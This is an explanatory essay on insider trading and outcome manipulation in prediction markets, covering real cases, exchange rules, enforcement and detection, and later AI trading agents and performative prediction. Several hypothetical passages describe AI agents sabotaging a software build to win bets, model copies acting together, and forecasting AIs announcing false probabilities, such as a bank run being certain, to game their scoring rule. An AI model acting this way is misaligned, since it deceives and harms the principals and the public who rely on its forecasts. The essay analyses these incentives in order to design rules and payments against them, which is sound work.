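Former congressman George Santos blamed a delayed flight. Kalshi spotted the trades and referred them to the CFTC, Fortune (2026) reported. Kalshi also banned him for life and fined him $71,356, according to WNYC's *Kalshi bans former congressman George Santos for life*. He settled with the CFTC without admitting or denying its findings, according to The Block's *Former Rep. George Santos agrees to pay $35,000 in CFTC settlement*.

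Better-informed traders usually limit price manipulation, but nobody knew more about Santos's plans than he did. His control over the event made his posts believable, so he could profit from the contract whether or not he attended.

Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, changed the outcome of bets on what would be said during the company's earnings call in October 2025. At the end of the call, he told listeners that he had been tracking the bets, and then read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) put the betting at $84,000. Kalshi accounted for $80,933 of it, according to DeFi Rate's *Coinbase CEO Says Earnings-Call Stunt Was ‘Fun’ After Triggering Prediction Markets*. There is no sign that Armstrong had money on the result, so a ban on trading by the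 people concerned would not have stopped him. Nor would it have stopped him from doing the same thing at the request of a friend who owned the contracts.

Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports that in September 2026 the CFTC warned exchanges to deal with this risk before they list contracts on what a person will say or which events they will attend.

### The dispute over insiders

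Hardly anyone defends rigged pitches, but people disagree about whether to allow trading by those who know more than other traders and have done nothing to influence the event. Robin Hanson and others want to let them trade because their trades make the price more accurate.

Todd Haugh, John Holden and Matthew Turk, who teach business law, make this case in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders*. Their example of the kind of trader these markets need is a 21-year-old who flew from Cincinnati to San Francisco before the 2026 Super Bowl and timed the national anthem rehearsals with a stopwatch from outside the stadium. He reportedly made more than $50,000 betting on the anthem's length. Like Macey and Enriques, Haugh, Holden and Turk would punish insider trading only where it involves deception or a breach of duty. They see less need to protect investors' confidence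 in prediction markets than in stock markets, which have to attract capital.

Critics such as Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, describe insiders' profits as transfers from ordinary traders to people with secrets, some of which were stolen from governments or employers. Traders who expect to face insiders may also stop offering contracts, and prices then reflect the knowledge of fewer people. According to Mondaq, the CFTC's request for public comment in March 2026 raised both possibilities: that informed traders make prices more reliable, and that they bring manipulation and unfairness.

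The more serious objection for a forecasting system is that the person with inside knowledge often controls the outcome. Unlike the man with the stopwatch, the anthem singer could win any close bet by holding the last note a second longer. The pseudonymous blogger Lsusr, in *Prediction Markets are for Outcomes Beyond Our Control*, gives the example of a market on whether Lsusr will publish a post tomorrow. If $500 is enough to get Lsusr to publish or stay silent, the market works only while traders can win less than $500 from it. Above that, someone can buy the outcome. One commenter replied that Lsusr's friends should still trade, since they know Lsusr's habits but don't control whether Lsusr publishes.

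A trader may also know an outcome but no longer be able to change it. The reality show *Survivor* airs months after filming, so a crew member who knows the winner can't change the result. Betting may still break a confidentiality agreement, but it doesn't put the outcome at risk. The same is true of an engineer who has finished work on a release and lost access to the code. That access has to stay closed until settlement, because an engineer who trades and later regains it has a reason to use it to win the bet.

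A tester at the company who can read the test results but can't merge code is a good candidate to trade in the release market. But if the release needs the tester's approval, the tester can delay it by withholding approval. Rules about information can't then separate the tester's knowledge from the tester's power over the release.

The company could still use what such testers know by asking them for unpaid forecasts and sharing those with colleagues who trade. Or it could let them buy "on time" contracts but not "late" ones, since one engineer can cause a delay alone but can rarely guarantee a punctual release. Under that rule, the price would not reflect some of their bad news, and an engineer with many "on time" contracts might ship unfinished work.

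### What the rules forbid

The main US rule, CFTC Rule 180.1, is about deception. According to FindLaw's *Prohibition on the employment, or attempted employment, of manipulative and deceptive devices*, it forbids manipulative schemes, misleading statements about material facts, fraud and false market reports. It does not require traders to reveal what they know unless their silence would make something they have said misleading.

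This makes it easier to prosecute people who trade on confidential information than people who trade on outcomes they control. A trader who uses an employer's confidential information deceives the employer, but Santos's travel plans were his own, so he could not misappropriate them. Akin Gump thinks this is why the CFTC charged him with manipulation. A staff member who learned that he would miss the speech and bet on it could have faced an insider-trading charge. If the concern is outcome manipulation, this seems backwards, because only Santos could decide whether he attended.

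An internal market avoids part of this problem. The company owns the information and can authorise its staff to trade on it, so an engineer who does that deceives nobody. But an engineer who buys contracts that pay out if the project is late, and then secretly breaks the build, is still deceiving the company.

Kalshi's Rule 5.17(z) goes much further and bars anyone who can influence an event from trading on it, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". Kalshi doesn't have to show that the trader used the influence, had secret information or misled anyone, which made the candidates' cases simple to decide. But read literally, the rule also bars every voter from betting on an election, and in a company it would exclude almost everyone who worked on the release. An internal market would do better to name the people who could change the result alone or in a small group.

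Enforcement grew quickly in 2026. In April the CFTC brought its first insider-trading complaint over event contracts, against Gannon Van Dyke, the soldier accused of trading on the operation to remove Nicolás Maduro. The CFTC alleged that he made more than $404,000, and it used for the first time a provision against trading on secrets from government work. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. In May prosecutors charged a Google engineer who allegedly made more than $1 million by betting on the company's search rankings. Santos's case, in July, was the CFTC's first charge of manipulation in a prediction market. Because he settled, no court has tested the CFTC's legal theory.

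Penalties deter a trader only if they are large compared with the chance of escaping them. If a scheme earns *G*, and a trader who is caught gives up *G* and pays a fine of *F*, the scheme loses money on average when the chance of being caught is above

*G*/(*G* + *F*).

Santos gave up about $17,570 and paid the CFTC $17,500, so those penalties alone would deter a similar trader only if the chance of being caught were above 50%. If Kalshi's fine was entirely in addition to these amounts, the threshold falls to about 17%. These estimates leave out damage to a trader's reputation and the risk of prison. Prison matters much more in the pitching case, where one of the charges against Clase, wire fraud conspiracy, carries up to 20 years.

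### Position limits

A position limit caps the number of contracts a trader can use to recover the cost of an intervention. The 200-contract limit in the release market made a $300 sabotage unprofitable for one agent, though not for two agents sharing the cost. Baseball has adopted a similar limit since the Clase case. A bet on a single pitch can't exceed $200, according to Syracuse Law Review, and bettors can't include it in a parlay, which pays only if all its predictions come true.

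At even odds, a $200 bet on a ball would win $200, so the gamblers would need 70 winning bets to recover the $14,000 in bribes they allegedly promised for the pitch on June 27, 2025. They couldn't do that with one account and would find it awkward with five, but a group with a hundred accounts could still make a profit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, one bettor had accounts on two betting platforms. If each platform applied its limit separately, that person could bet up to the limit on both.

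Limits also keep honest information out of the price. In the automated market with *b* = 1,000, moving "late" from $0.20 to $0.90 takes 3,584 contracts. An engineer who is almost certain of a delay but can hold only 200 contracts moves the price to just $0.23. It would take 18 such traders, each buying 200 contracts, for the manager to see a price of $0.90.

A cap on the whole market is harder to evade than a cap on each account. In an automated market, *b* already limits how much all accounts together can take from the market maker. An exchange with an order book could instead limit the number of contracts outstanding. Either cap can keep the possible winnings below the cost of causing the event, which is the condition in Lsusr's $500 example.

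### Identity checks

An exchange that verifies its customers can combine one person's accounts and compare customers' names with lists of people who control an event. According to ABC News' *Survival is at stake* (2026), Kalshi does this for politics by matching names and collecting federal campaign records to find paid staff, who may not trade on elections. Its head of enforcement says these checks have prevented hundreds of cases of insider trading. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first three months of 2026.

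Unlike election candidates, the people who could delay a product or cause a website outage aren't publicly listed. A company running its own market can identify them more easily, because its access records show who can merge code and approve a release.

Identity checks establish who owns an account but not who chooses its bets. Clase's $15,000 allegedly went to someone else to bet. The betting platforms in that case prohibited customers from betting on another person's behalf, but such a ban is hard to enforce when the go-between can pass the identity check with their own documents. Where there are no checks, one person can easily split bets across several accounts. One person could have owned all six of the new Polymarket wallets that Mitts and Ofir describe, which made about $1.2 million from contracts on a US strike against Iran in February 2026.

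Strict checks on one exchange can also push suspicious traders to another. Ars Technica's *The US is betting on AI to catch insider trading* (2026) reports that the CFTC is looking for Americans who reach Polymarket's offshore exchange through virtual private networks, which hide their location.

### Delayed payment

Holding a trader's winnings for a month gives investigators time to act before the trader can withdraw the money. This makes a fine or refund much easier to collect, though it doesn't prevent manipulation. The hold has to cover money from sales as well as settlement payments, because traders can sell their contracts before the market settles, as Santos did.

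A one-month delay would have been too short for the full investigation in either of the main cases. Santos settled with the CFTC more than five months after his trades, and the pitch-rigging scheme ran for about two years before baseball put the pitchers on leave. A delay therefore works best if the exchange extends it when an early check finds something suspicious. Splitting winnings across accounts weakens a delay too. If a trader spreads $20,000 over 40 accounts, each receives $500, and the exchange may release the money without checking any of them.

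Delaying payouts also costs honest traders money. At an interest rate of 5% a year, waiting 30 days for $1 costs about 0.4 cents. That is trivial for someone who bought at 30 cents, but it is a fifth of the profit for someone who bought at 98 cents, so prices for nearly certain events would become a little less accurate.

### What the trading record can reveal

Mitts and Ofir examined Polymarket's records from February 2024 to February 2026, covering more than 93,000 markets and nearly 50,000 wallets. They scored each wallet separately in each market, because someone may have inside knowledge of one event but not another. The score combines five signals. Two measure the size of the bet, compared with other people's bets in that market and with the trader's own usual bets. The others measure how profitable the bet was, how close to the event the trader placed it, and how far the trader's bets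 favored one side.

The screen flagged 210,718 pairs, which won 69.9% of the time. That is more than 60 standard deviations above the rate expected by chance, which Mitts and Ofir estimated by shuffling the data. They estimate the unusual profits at $143 million and consider this a minimum, because the screen covers only purchases, ignores positions under $500 and misses traders who deliberately keep their bets small.

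These numbers are less decisive than they look. Profit is one of the five signals, so the screen tends to select winners. With so many pairs, even a modest difference can amount to 60 standard deviations. If the pairs were independent and each had an even chance of winning, the difference would be about 6.5 percentage points. The average unusual profit is only about $680 per pair. There are also more than four flagged pairs for every wallet in the data, and few people can have secret information about four separate events. Many of the flagged traders were probably skilful or lucky, although trades like those before the Iran strike are hard to explain that way.

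Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that they can't rule out coincidence, and that a profitable trade may have been a hedge against a loss elsewhere. Their screen may also fail to distinguish traders who manipulate the outcome from those who guess or have inside information. Suppose three people each buy 1,000 "late" contracts at 30 cents on Thursday evening. One is guessing, another has read the failing tests, and the third is about to break the build. All three make $700, and all five signals could be identical for each of them. Telling them apart takes evidence from outside the market, such as who had access to the test results and who merged the change.

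Abuse is even harder to catch when the bets are small. In October 2026 Kalshi was examining a handful of small long-shot bets that had correctly picked the next White House press secretary, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026). The bettors could have been lucky, seen a leak, or had a say in the appointment. A screen that ignores positions under $500 would also have missed all three congressional candidates.

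If manipulation is rare, even a good screen will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 1 position in 1,000 belongs to someone who changed the outcome, and a screen catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. Only about 4% of the flagged positions would belong to manipulators, so a flag can justify an investigation but not a penalty. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, described the agency's AI tools as helping it decide where to investigate and when to demand a trader's records.

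An operator with many similar events can test directly whether an agent is changing outcomes. It could bar the agent from trading on a random selection of releases, then compare how often those ship late with how often the others do. Sabotage would raise the rate of late releases where the agent could trade, whereas knowledge or luck would not. If sabotage doubled the rate from 20% to 40%, the operator would need about 80 releases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. That would take eight years at a company with 20 releases a year, but an operator that asks an AI thousands of questions a day could finish the test quickly.

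### When the trader is an AI agent

Rule 180.1 applies to "any person" who "directly or indirectly" acts "intentionally or recklessly". An AI agent is not a legal person, so the people behind it have to answer for its trades. If an owner tells an agent to buy "late" contracts and break the build, the owner has acted indirectly and intentionally. The case is harder if the owner only tells the agent to make money and the agent comes up with the sabotage by itself.

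A prosecutor would then have to argue that the owner was reckless. That argument would be strong against someone who gave a profit-seeking agent commit rights to the code it was betting on, but weaker if the agent had used a flaw that nobody expected. The rule's text doesn't address software agents, and regulators are still working through this. AI in derivatives markets was one of three topics at the first meeting of the CFTC's Innovation Advisory Committee in August 2026, according to Levin and colleagues.

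Kalshi's rule is easier to apply because it depends on influence and not on anyone's state of mind. An operator can go further and make the account's owner responsible for everything the agent does, whatever the owner intended. The reason for doing so is that the owner can restrict the agent's tools, which the exchange generally can't. Full responsibility may still seem harsh on a hobbyist with a forecasting bot, for whom losing the prize would usually be penalty enough. If bots with many different owners misbehave in the same way, the fault may lie in the underlying model, and its developer should share the liability.

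AI also makes it easy to split a position across accounts. One owner can run 50 copies of a model in 50 accounts, so position limits should apply to the owner. It is harder to decide whether copies with different owners should count as one trader. Suppose 50 such copies each buy 200 "late" contracts in the release market with *b* = 1,000. If the release is late, they make about $1,609 in total, an average of $32 each. An agent that cared only about its own account would not spend $300 on sabotage, but one that valued its copies' winnings as much as its own would. The manager may also mistake the 50 accounts for 50 independent opinions, though copies of the same model are closer to a single opinion.

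An exchange can manage these risks only if it knows what kinds of agents are trading. It should ask each agent's owner for the following information, in confidence where necessary.

| What the owner discloses | What the exchange can do with it |
|---|---|
| The person or company that answers for the agent, and all its other accounts | Apply one position limit and collect any fine |
| The model, its version and its developer | Count how many contracts copies of one model hold |
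| Everything the agent can change, including code, websites and payments | Block it from contracts on those things |
| Bets elsewhere, bonuses and other rewards linked to the event | Work out the agent's full stake |
| Logs of the agent's actions, which the agent can't edit | Check whether it touched the event before a suspicious win |

A rule that blocks agents based on their tools needs a threshold. An agent with a web browser and an email account has some influence over almost anything, so a ban on all influence would exclude it from nearly every contract. Applying the break-even test to each contract is more useful. An agent's owner should also report each new tool before the agent gets it, so the exchange can check the agent's open positions. A company can check the owner's answers against its own access records, but a public exchange mostly has to rely on spot checks and penalties for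 false answers.

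## When publishing the forecast is enough to change the outcome

An AI that can only answer questions can still change an outcome if readers react to its forecast, which is called performative prediction. Such an AI would pass every check on its tools, since it can't merge code, place trades or send email, and an access log wouldn't show the forecast's effect on readers.

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster announces, and *f*(*p*) is the true probability once people have heard the announcement. If nobody reacts, *f*(*p*) is the same number for every *p*, and a proper scoring rule works as intended. If people do react, the forecaster partly determines the probability it is supposed to estimate.

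### Forecasts that stay true after publication

A published forecast *p* is a fixed point if *f*(*p*), the probability of the event after everyone has reacted to the forecast, equals *p*, so that the forecast is still accurate. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that an accurate public forecast exists whenever *f* is continuous. Their argument is that the curve *f*(*p*) starts at or above zero when *p* is 0 and ends at or below one when *p* is 1, so an unbroken curve has to meet the diagonal, where *f*(*p*) = *p*.

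A sudden reaction to the forecast can leave no fixed point. Suppose the manager of the software release brings in extra staff whenever the forecast chance of a delay is above 50%, and this cuts the true chance from 70% to 20%. Any forecast above 50% then makes the true chance 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 70%, so no forecast can be accurate. If the manager's probability of bringing in staff instead rises smoothly with the forecast, so that *f*(*p*) = 0.7 − 0.5*p*, a forecast of about 47% is accurate.

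There can also be several fixed points, some much worse for the public than others.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast when deciding whether to withdraw their money, and the true probability of a run becomes

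*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The fixed points are *p* = 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, because one of the brackets is zero at each of these values. The function is an illustration, not an estimate of how real depositors behave.

Suppose the newspaper pays the AI by the quadratic score, which is one minus twice the Brier loss. The expected Brier loss is (*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)). If the AI honestly announces 10%, the true chance is also 10%, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the expected score is 1 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.82.

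If the AI announces that a run is certain, the true chance becomes

*f*(1) = 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946.

The expected loss is now 0.054² + 0.946 × 0.054 = 0.054, and the expected score is 1 − 0.108 = 0.892.

| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement | Expected Brier loss | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 | 0.820 |
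| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 | 0.892 |

The AI scores highest by announcing that a bank run is certain, which raises the chance of one from 10% to 94.6%. This forecast overstates the danger by 5.4 percentage points, but the AI gains more from making the outcome predictable than it loses through the error. If the newspaper refused to print any forecast above 50%, the AI would score highest by announcing about 3%, and readers would then underestimate the danger. Even if the AI could give only accurate forecasts, it would score 0.82 whether the bank would probably survive or probably fail.

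### Why a proper scoring rule rewards a small lie

Suppose the AI lowers its forecast from 10% to 9%. The true chance falls to about 9.6%, so the misreport adds 0.006², or about 0.00004, to the AI's expected loss. But the outcome also becomes slightly more predictable, which reduces the expected loss by about 0.003, roughly 80 times as much. The gain outweighs the penalty for small misreports because the gain is roughly proportional to the size of the misreport, while the penalty depends on the square of the error.

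Let *s* be the slope of *f*, the number of points the true probability moves when the forecast moves by one point. At a fixed point, raising the forecast changes the expected Brier loss at a rate of *s*(1 − 2*p*). This rate is zero only if people don't react to a small change in the forecast or if *p* is 50%. Other smooth scoring rules behave similarly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if *f* is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point.

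Every strictly proper scoring rule can provably fail to reward honesty, even when there is only one fixed point (a forecast that remains accurate once published) and people react only mildly. Suppose an event would have a 49% chance after an honest forecast of 49%, and each point of change in the forecast moves the true chance by half a point. The honest forecast has an expected Brier loss of 0.2499. If the forecaster announces 0% instead, the true chance falls to 24.5% and the expected loss to 0.245, so the false forecast scores slightly better.

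The error does have a limit, which depends on the forecaster's influence. Under the Brier rule, the best forecast between 0 and 1 satisfies

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *s*(*p* − ½),

so the error can't exceed half the steepest slope. If moving the forecast by ten points moves the truth by at most one, the forecast will be wrong by at most five points. Oesterheld and colleagues calculate a tighter limit for the logarithmic rule, which works out at about 2.2 points in this case. That would do little for the bank. Under the logarithmic rule, the AI would announce a chance of about 97%, and the true chance would be about 94%.

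In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear reactions, the best forecast under the quadratic rule was an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. These were toy models, but they suggest that sizeable errors can occur without a carefully chosen example.

For events with only two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as desired. The error depends on how much the scoring rule rewards a change in the true probability, compared with how sharply it penalises misreporting. An exponential scoring rule can keep that ratio low everywhere, but its penalties are very uneven. To keep the error within one point when *s* can reach 0.5, the rule must penalise the same small misreport about 4,000 times as heavily when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a tight guarantee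 has this defect. An AI trained with such a rule might barely learn to forecast events with probabilities near 50%.

The exponential rule also determines which fixed point the forecaster chooses. One version would lead the newspaper's AI to announce close to 90%, and its mirror image close to 10%. A designer who knows that a bank run is the bad outcome can pick the second version, but many questions have no outcome that is so clearly worse.

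With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given amount of influence. Suppose the bank may suffer a run, be taken over, or carry on as before. The forecaster can shift probability between these outcomes in a direction that barely changes the score an honest forecaster would expect. If people react to that shift in a way that makes the final outcome more predictable, the forecaster gains from the lie. Oesterheld and colleagues construct such a reaction for any proper scoring rule. The unavoidable error in their proof is only about 0.013 times the forecaster's influence when that influence is weak. The result therefore rules out a perfect scoring rule, but not one that is accurate enough for most purposes.

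### Markets and training methods that avoid the incentive

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that a forecaster can reduce its expected loss by learning about the world or by steering it. Procedures that reward only learning tend to end at a fixed point.

The simplest method is to publish a forecast, observe how often the event then happens, publish that frequency, and repeat. With the bank-run function, an AI that starts at 50% would move to 47.6%, then 44.6%, and eventually settle near 10%. One that starts at 70% would move to 71.8%, then 73.8%, and settle near 90%. Some training methods work similarly. After each outcome, they adjust the forecast in the direction that would have scored better, ignoring the forecast's effect on the outcome.

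Reinforcement learning can reward a forecaster for changing the outcome. If the training algorithm tries several forecasts in public and reinforces whichever gets the highest reward, the forecaster will learn to predict a bank run with certainty, because the forecast helps cause the run. *FutureWorld*, which trains agents on the rewards from live questions, would create this incentive if the public read its agents' forecasts and reacted. A developer can also create the incentive accidentally by training many models safely and then keeping the one with the best live score.

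Each trader in a prediction market has only a small influence on the market's forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues model that forecast as an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by each trader's share of the capital. If the true probability moves one for one with the market's forecast, a trader with 1% of the weight would misreport by at most half a percentage point under the Brier rule. The market's forecast is therefore close to a fixed point when every trader has a small weight.

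The model assumes that every trader forecasts once and knows how the public will react. It also assumes that traders are small and act separately. But the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) found that ten wallets accounted for 17% of Polymarket's trading volume on US congressional races, and copies of one AI model may not act separately.

A forecast can reach a fixed point and still lead to a bad outcome. A market that settles at 90% has forecast the bank run accurately, but it has also helped to cause it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never contradict the forecast. The newspaper would see runs at nine in ten such banks and conclude that its AI was an excellent forecaster, but it would have no data on what would have happened if the forecast had been 10%.

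### Audits

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) asks whether the threat of an audit could keep a forecaster honest. In the main version of the model, an event has probability *q* before the forecast is published, and publishing a forecast of *p* moves that probability part of the way towards *p*. The auditor is more likely to catch a forecaster whose forecast is further from *q*.

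Suppose *q* is 70% and the forecast moves the true chance a quarter of the way towards itself. Under the Brier rule with no audit, the forecaster does best by announcing 80%. Now suppose the chance of failing an audit is the square of the misreport, so a ten-point misreport fails 1% of the time. A penalty of 4.5 times the largest possible Brier loss would bring the best forecast down to 71%. A larger penalty would bring it closer to 70%, but no finite penalty makes announcing exactly 70% the best choice, because the audit hardly ever catches a very small misreport.

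Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed fee and relying on the audit alone. The forecaster then gains nothing by influencing the outcome, and it avoids the penalty by reporting *q*. But the auditor needs an independent estimate of *q*, and a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one. Chan adds that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. A fixed fee also gives the forecaster little reason to investigate the question carefully.

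Passing the audit may even require publishing the wrong number. Chan also considers elections in which a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. In that version of the model, a candidate's chance of winning falls from 90% to 64% when the forecaster honestly announces 90%. The forecaster would pass the audit but mislead everyone who relied on the published figure.

### Conditional forecasts and corrected scores

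Boeken and colleagues first change what the forecaster is asked to predict. The manager whose reaction made every forecast wrong could instead ask for the chance of a delay with extra staff (20%) and without it (70%). Both probabilities stay correct whatever the manager does next, provided the forecast affects the release only through the staffing decision.

This guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster may still have a reason to give a different one. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict and announces a terrible jam there. The drivers all take Route B, which is easy to predict. The forecaster scores well on Route B, and nobody tests the false claim about Route A. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule, apart from one that gives the same score whatever happens, removes this incentive for every way in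 which a forecast might influence the conditions. For any other ordinary rule, they can construct a case where honest forecasts lead to a question that is hard to predict and a slightly false forecast leads to an easy one.

If someone uses the forecasts to choose between options, the principal can get around this result by rewarding the forecaster according to how well the choice turns out, plus a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be too small to make a worse option attractive to the forecaster, so the principal needs to know roughly how much better one option is than another.

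The other solution is to remove the reward for predictability from the score. The leftover term *q*(1 − *q*) in the Brier loss is what makes a certain outcome so attractive, and the principal can estimate it when one forecast covers several similar events. If *n* independent events follow a forecast of *p*, and a share *r* of them happen, the corrected loss is

(*r* − *p*)² − *r*(1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1).

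On average, the corrected loss equals the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. Suppose the company's AI announces a 30% chance of delay for each of ten similar releases, and four ship late. The corrected loss is 0.01 − 0.24/9, or about −0.017. A single result can be negative by chance, but the AI can't lower the average below zero by making the releases more predictable. In the bank-run example, the average corrected loss is zero for an accurate forecast and 0.003 for announcing that a run is certain.

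The correction needs at least two outcomes for each forecast, so it can't help with a run on one bank. It also gives the AI no reason to prefer the 10% fixed point to the 90% one. And it assumes that the events are independent, which fails if the AI can control them one by one. An agent that forecasts 50% for ten releases and then makes exactly five of them late has a corrected loss of −0.028. That is a much smaller gain than the 0.25 available under the ordinary Brier rule for making an evenly balanced event certain, but it still rewards sabotage.

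### When the forecast is a market price

A market price is also a public forecast, and a trader can change it by buying. Suppose an automated market with *b* = 1,000 puts the chance of the bank run at 10%. A trader who knows nothing about the bank buys 4,394 "run" contracts for $2,197, which moves the price to 90%. If depositors react to the price as they do in the newspaper example, the chance of a run rises to 90%, and the trader can expect to make $1,758. If they ignore it, the chance stays at 10%, and the trader can expect to lose $1,758.

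The scheme combines price manipulation with outcome manipulation and needs no action other than the trade. It works only if other traders leave the price high for long enough and the price then changes what depositors do.

Older evidence suggests that other traders quickly reverse attempts to move prices. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes a 1998 study in which Colin Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen horses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made 15 bets in two related markets on the 2000 US presidential election, and also studied manipulation attempts from the early twentieth century. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz concluded in a 2004 review that manipulation had little discernible effect on prices beyond a short transition.

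Rasooly and Rozzi tested this on a much larger scale. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets on the platform Manifold to three groups. They bought enough contracts to raise the price by five percentage points in one group and lower it by five points in another, which opened a ten-point gap between the two. They left the third group alone.

| Time since the trade | Remaining gap | Share of the push undone |
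|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The 60-day estimate has a 95% range of roughly three to eight points, so it is fairly uncertain but clearly above zero. The pushes were also cheap, because Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's play currency to move. At the time, 200 units were worth $2 in charitable donations.

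Busier markets recovered faster. After a week, traders had undone 51% of the push in markets with at least one trade in the day before the experiment, compared with 19% in the others. They had undone 47% in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus and 23% in the rest, although that difference could plausibly be due to chance. A forecast from elsewhere should help traders correct a price, because traders who have nothing to check the price against may treat it as information. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a push never fades if every trader adopts the market price as their own belief.

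This helps reconcile the results with Camerer's. Racegoers had a good idea of what the odds should be, the race was about to start, and Camerer cancelled the bets. The Manifold markets had 27 traders on average, and their questions often took months to resolve.

Play money was probably not the main reason the pushes lasted. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, with four-point pushes that cost $15.72 on average. The markets they pushed up still had higher prices on every day they measured, though the gap narrowed over the six days after the push.

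The experiment is weaker evidence about the largest markets, where a five-point push costs far more and professional traders have more reason to correct it. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with one very rich and biased trader. The trader could move the price only temporarily, but the distortion was larger and lasted longer when other traders followed the price or were slow to change their minds. But many real markets are small. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that 87% of the markets on the 2026 congressional races held less than $10,000.

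### Do people act on the price?

Many people now see prediction market prices. Fortune (2026) reported that CNN commentators use Kalshi's prices to discuss candidates' chances in a segment called "The Odds", and Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) notes that Kalshi has a similar partnership with CNBC. In a poll of 1,000 likely voters published by the investment firm Paradigm (2026), more than a third said they used prediction markets. Bashir (2026), in *How Prediction Markets Are Becoming an Information Source for US Voters*, reports that 19% looked at the odds without betting. These figures measure exposure to the odds, not whether the odds changed anyone's plans.

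Warnings about how prediction markets affect voters go beyond the available evidence. Election administrators told Fortune (2026) before the November midterms that betting could damage confidence in elections. Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* raises the possibility that long odds will discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. Neither source estimates how many people a market price has influenced. Smart and colleagues cite research suggesting that opinion polls can sway voters, but say the effect of prediction markets on elections is empirically unresolved.

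A US appeals court reached a similar view when the CFTC tried to stop Kalshi's election contracts. The CFTC had warned that prices could affect fundraising, campaign morale, voters' preferences and turnout. According to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions*, the court found too little concrete evidence to keep the contracts off the market during the appeal. It added that its analysis might change with proof that campaigns were urging supporters to buy contracts or that prices were confusing voters about who could win. The CFTC dropped the case in May 2025, so the court never decided the question.

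Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. High odds might attract donors and volunteers to a candidate, or they might persuade the candidate's supporters that they needn't vote. If a trader pushes up the price and holds the contracts until the election, the trader profits from the first reaction and loses from the second. Someone who wants the other candidate to win might push up the same price to make those supporters complacent.

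Officials and managers have a more obvious reason to react, since they often request forecasts in order to act on them. An organisation can measure this reaction more easily than an election researcher can, using a randomised test like the one that can reveal sabotage. It would show staff the forecasts for a random half of its releases and withhold the rest. If showing the forecasts raised the rate of late releases from 20% to 30%, the organisation would need about 290 releases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

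## Paying forecasters so that harmful action earns nothing

A forecaster has no reason to cause a delay if its pay falls whenever a delay becomes more likely. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) calls a payment rule principal-aligned if it never gives a forecaster a reason to harm the principal, and identifies which proper scoring rules meet this condition.

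### A bounty for the good outcome

Suppose the company wants its release to be on time, and the agent reports a probability *p* that it will be. The company pays the agent 2*p* − *p*² if the release is on time and −*p*² if it is late. If the true probability is *q*, the agent's expected pay is

*q*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*² − (*p* − *q*)².

The penalty for misreporting, (*p* − *q*)², is the same as in the Brier loss, so the agent does best by reporting *q* and the rule is strictly proper. An honest agent's expected pay is *q*², which rises with *q*. If the agent makes a punctual release less likely, its expected pay falls, even if it changes its forecast to match.

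If the company multiplies these amounts by $1,000 and the chance of an on-time release is 80%, the agent receives $960 for an on-time release and owes $640 for a late one, so it earns $640 on average. If it spends $300 on sabotage to guarantee a delay and forecasts one, it earns nothing and loses the $300. Guaranteeing an on-time release would raise its pay to $1,000, so it would spend $300 on fixing bugs to do that. The company can also pay a fixed fee of $1,000 so that the agent never owes money, without changing the agent's incentives.

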